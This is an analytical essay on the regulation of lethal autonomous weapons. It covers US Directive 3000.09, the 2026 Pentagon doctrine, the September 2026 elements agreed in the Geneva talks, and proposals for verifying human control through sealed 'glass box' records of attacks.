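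What counts as the weapon can also change between attacks. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari argues that the expert group's final definition may cover networks in which different sensors and computers contribute to each attack. One drone might find a launcher, a ground computer classify it and a separate munition strike it, while the next attack uses different equipment. States might then have to review assets that are not weapons, though Sari says it is unclear whether the group intended this. A wide review makes sense for verifying restraint, because a munition that relies on another drone's camera to detect civilians cannot hold fire correctly if that camera fails.

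### American policy and the British comparison

The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023) covers the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Contrary to some news reports, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

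US Defense Department policy requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Paul Scharre (2023) of CNAS notes that the 2023 version of the policy added bureaucracy to support this process.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

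Suppose a launcher drives out of the permitted area 3 seconds into the munition's 8-second dive. Asking an operator takes 5 seconds with the delays used earlier, so the answer would arrive at impact. The munition can abort no later than 5 seconds into the dive, so it can comply only by terminating the attack without waiting for the answer. Designers should make termination the default whenever a reply could not arrive before the last abort time.

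The rule also depends on how well the limits are chosen. A truck carrying a family may be inside the permitted area, within the permitted time and a good match for the target profile. Unless the limits also require that no civilians be present, the munition can complete its attack without breaking them. The commander would still have a duty under Article 57(2)(b) to cancel the attack, but nothing in the software would cancel it.

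Britain is a party to the Protocol, so its reviews are a treaty obligation. In the Geneva debate, it wanted the wording on new weapons to stay close to the existing legal duty, with a separate clause for material modifications. It saw particular value in states voluntarily sharing their review practices, which could build confidence in one another's standards. The American directive goes further than Article 36 by specifying what a weapon must be designed to do when it cannot stay within its limits. Neither sets a maximum false engagement rate, and the American test manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, leaves the number of trials to testers.

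### The 2026 revisions in Washington

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that a presidential memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline fell around September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

Bloomberg also reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine states that people currently initiate actions, and describes future systems in which AI would initiate them "with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

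The doctrine guides how commanders choose and attack targets, so it does not replace the directive's rules for weapons. But a person monitoring an action that software has started can at most veto it. As software starts more attacks, the directive's option of asking an operator becomes less useful, and it matters more whether the weapon can stop an attack by itself.

The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Whether that is true depends on what counts as AI, because Patriot's automatic mode has long allowed software to fire unless an operator intervenes.

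More automation could also help people hold fire. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to review. This could reveal a school that military records had missed, although a map would not show that a family had just climbed into a truck.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would need a means of intervention or termination, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that the weapons worked in realistic conditions against opponents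 who adapt. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which would make thousands of trials even harder to afford.

The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns would have benefited from one, because nobody knew how often crews had stopped a false attack in time. But a munition that correctly rejects a civilian truck has not failed, and arguably has not selected a target, so on a narrow reading neither the repository nor the required records would include the rejection. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring records of every decision to withhold or abort an attack.

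It is unclear whether these provisions will become law, since a committee's draft still has to pass both chambers. Other proposals differ in what they cover. S. 4697, a U.S. Senate bill, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Read literally, the "or" could include a weapon system that only identifies targets, whereas the directive's definition requires a weapon to both select and engage them.

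### The elements adopted in September

On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a set of possible elements for a future agreement. Paragraph 25, which Sari quotes, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

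In the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained how the group understood this paragraph. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A munition that searches for any member of a category, such as rocket launchers, fits. A munition is treated differently when the people planning the attack have themselves identified a specific group, such as a particular formation. The skeets from a CBU-105 might therefore fall outside the description when an officer has chosen the column of vehicles below them, even though each skeet finds its own vehicle.

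The other elements changed considerably during the final negotiations. The table compares the December draft with what the chair, Türkiye and Human Rights Watch have said about the later text.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated effects | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | People must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects in different circumstances |
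| Timely deactivation | States should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction | Measures for exercising human control and judgement; the chair's summary does not list them individually |
| Testing | Testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations | Measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life; no reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability |
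| Legal reviews | States "should" review new and modified weapons | The last-day text used "must", which Türkiye reads as reflecting each state's existing obligations |
| Incidents | States must have effective internal mechanisms for investigation and reporting | Measures on responsibility and accountability, after the chair shortened the investigation clause on 3 September |

The chair presented the result to states the following week. His summary, in another United Nations transcript, confirms the requirement about anticipated effects but does not show whether the wording on timely deactivation, realistic simulations or incident investigation survived. The December wording on deactivation was already weak, because the "and/or" meant a state could have complied by fitting a timer that destroyed the munition at the end of its mission, without giving anyone a way to stop an attack.

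Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. It says the text lost references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that the group also removed references to design and development. These cuts matter for restraint because designers decide long before a mission whether a munition can abort and whether it records the reason.

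Britain had explained to the group that traceability in this field usually means the ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's outputs. Auditors need this ability to distinguish restraint from a fault. A state can still keep the records this requires, but the elements give other states little basis for asking to see them.

### The decision in November

These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, Anews reported. The instrument could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding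 agreement by the end of 2026.

Austria had argued beforehand that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes, and called for negotiations on a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Britain and China took less definite positions and emphasised a mandate that all sides could accept.

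Many states support binding rules, but counts of their support measure different things. In September, 76 states favoured moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, including 70 members of the convention. During the November meeting, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC cited a call by 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. But the expert group works by consensus, so a majority cannot force a treaty on the states most likely to build these weapons.

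The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Before the September session, an ICRC working paper (2026) had proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and limiting the rest to objects that are military "by nature". A rocket launcher qualifies, but a civilian truck carrying troops does not, because it is a military objective only through the soldiers' use of it. Under this limit, munitions would not need to determine during a dive whether a target was still in military use, which is one of the hardest judgements. They would still need to abort if civilians walked up to the launcher.

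### Sealed records of attacks

An agreement would be stronger if states could check that others were complying, but many weapons agreements have no system for this. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the convention's protocol on blinding lasers contains no compliance measures, and that states regularly respect some rules that lack them. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions require reports and provide for inquiries. The strictest arrangements, such as the one for chemical weapons, include inspections by an international organisation.

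Inspecting an autonomous weapon would reveal less than inspecting a stock of chemicals. The United States (2020) gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. If an operator fires it at one particular tank, it is semi-autonomous under American policy. If the operator sends it to loiter and find a tank, the same missile can count as autonomous. An inspector who took the missile apart could not tell how its owner would use it.

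Software makes verification harder, because a drone that already finds and tracks targets might need only a different setting or a new program to attack without permission. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no such option, and they expect states to reject any attempt as too intrusive.

They therefore propose checking attacks afterwards. Their 2013 treaty proposal would ban autonomous attacks, except for some defences against incoming missiles, and still allow remotely operated weapons. If an attack were disputed, the state would have to show that a person had ordered it.

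Suppose an operator uses an armed drone to attack a truck. The operator's console records the video on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes from physical keys that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record. A device attached to the console calculates a hash of the record and adds the time of the command to form an identifier. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because its design is public. It sends the identifier to a second glass box on the drone, which independently records when the missile leaves.

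The result might look like this, with invented times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:05.0 | The operator orders the attack, and the console's glass box seals the record |
| 14:02:05.6 | The drone's glass box detects the launch |
| 14:02:06.2 | The drone's glass box receives the identifier from the console |

Inspectors visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the identifying hashes into an international database. If another state later alleges that the drone attacked by itself, the accused state produces the record. The inspectors check that the record matches its stored hash and that the command came before the launch. If the launch was stamped 14:02:04.1 and the order was sealed at 14:02:05.0, the order could not have caused the launch. The clocks have to agree closely, as with the munition's own recorder.

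### Secrecy and software updates

The design protects most military secrets well. The treaty organisation holds only hashes, from which nobody can recover the video or the weapon's technical details. The state opens a record only when the evidence justifies an inquiry.

An opponent who stole the database could use the times stored beside the hashes to learn how often a state attacks and at what hours. Gubrud and Altmann overlook this when they say that a stolen database would contain only "strings of gibberish". Encrypting the times until an inquiry begins would reduce the risk.

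The proposal would let a state reveal only selected details, but this also requires more than it describes. A single hash can check only a complete record, so if the state removes the map and hands over the rest, the hash no longer matches. The state would have to hash the map, the video and the commands separately in advance so that inspectors could check one without seeing the others.

The order of command and launch is evidence of human control whichever software version the drone runs, so the proposal still works after updates and the state doesn't have to share its code. That is a considerable advantage, since Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the elements should require states to share source code or training data. However, the glass boxes provide evidence only about the weapons that carry them. A state could keep unregistered drones, or remove the boxes when a war begins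 and inspectors can no longer visit. Gubrud and Altmann expect large programmes to develop and test autonomous weapons to be hard to hide, which is more plausible for a new type of aircraft than for new software on an existing drone.

Their biggest assumption is that members of such a treaty would accept inspections and monitoring devices as long as these revealed little. That may not hold, since the states now negotiating in Geneva could not agree to keep the word "traceability".

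### Human control is not proof of restraint

Even a perfect record of human control would not show whether the operator considered the evidence. An operator may have ordered an attack after looking at a marked target for half a second, as in the experiments on automation bias. The video would show only what was on the screen and that someone pressed the button. Gubrud and Altmann set a stricter standard, under which a commander who lacks enough information to tell combatants from civilians must hold fire. Inspectors could check the video against that standard and find that no one could have identified the target from the footage.

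The glass boxes seal a record only when a weapon attacks, so they don't document decisions to hold fire. If a drone's software detects a family and the drone turns away, the database contains nothing, just as it would if the camera had failed or the drone had never taken off. An inquiry normally begins with evidence that an attack broke the rules, so a decision to hold fire would not normally prompt one.

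| What another state wants to know | What sealed records could show |
|---|---|
| Did a person order this attack? | Yes, if the weapon is registered and both glass boxes work |
| Did that person judge the evidence properly? | Partly, from the video that was on the screen |
| Did the weapon attack only within its permitted area and time? | Yes, if the box also records position and the limits were sealed before launch |
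| Did it hold fire because new evidence arrived? | No, because there is no attack to record |
| Will it hold fire next time? | No, because this depends on tests of the software it will then carry |

The third row may be the most useful. A new agreement may permit autonomous attacks within limits, as the December draft did. If it does, proof that a person ordered each attack would be irrelevant, and states would instead need to check compliance with limits on area, duration and the number of attacks. A glass box could do this without revealing how the classifier works.

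It could also check whether the defensive weapons that Gubrud and Altmann would exempt from their ban wait for a human decision until safety compels them to fire, as the two want. Suppose a ship's gun detects a missile 20 seconds before impact and must fire no later than 6 seconds before impact. If the sealed radar data show that the gun fired with 15 seconds left and no human command, it fired before it had to.

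To cover other decisions to hold fire, states could seal the log of every mission, whether or not the weapon attacked. Inspectors would then choose periods at random, and the state would open the logs from those periods. But these logs would show which sensor readings make the munition abort, and an opponent could use that knowledge to protect its launchers. A state is unlikely to reveal this to a potential enemy to demonstrate its restraint.

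A more limited exchange might be acceptable. The state could run its software on a computer that both sides have inspected, with a hash to show that the same version is installed in its munitions. Inspectors would choose pairs of scenarios and see only whether the software struck or held fire. Each result would still reveal something about what stops the munition, so the state would want to allow as few scenarios as possible. As with live trials, 30 scenarios without a false engagement would rule out only a false engagement rate above 9.5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 such scenarios, and inspectors would learn a great deal from them about how to make the munition hold fire.
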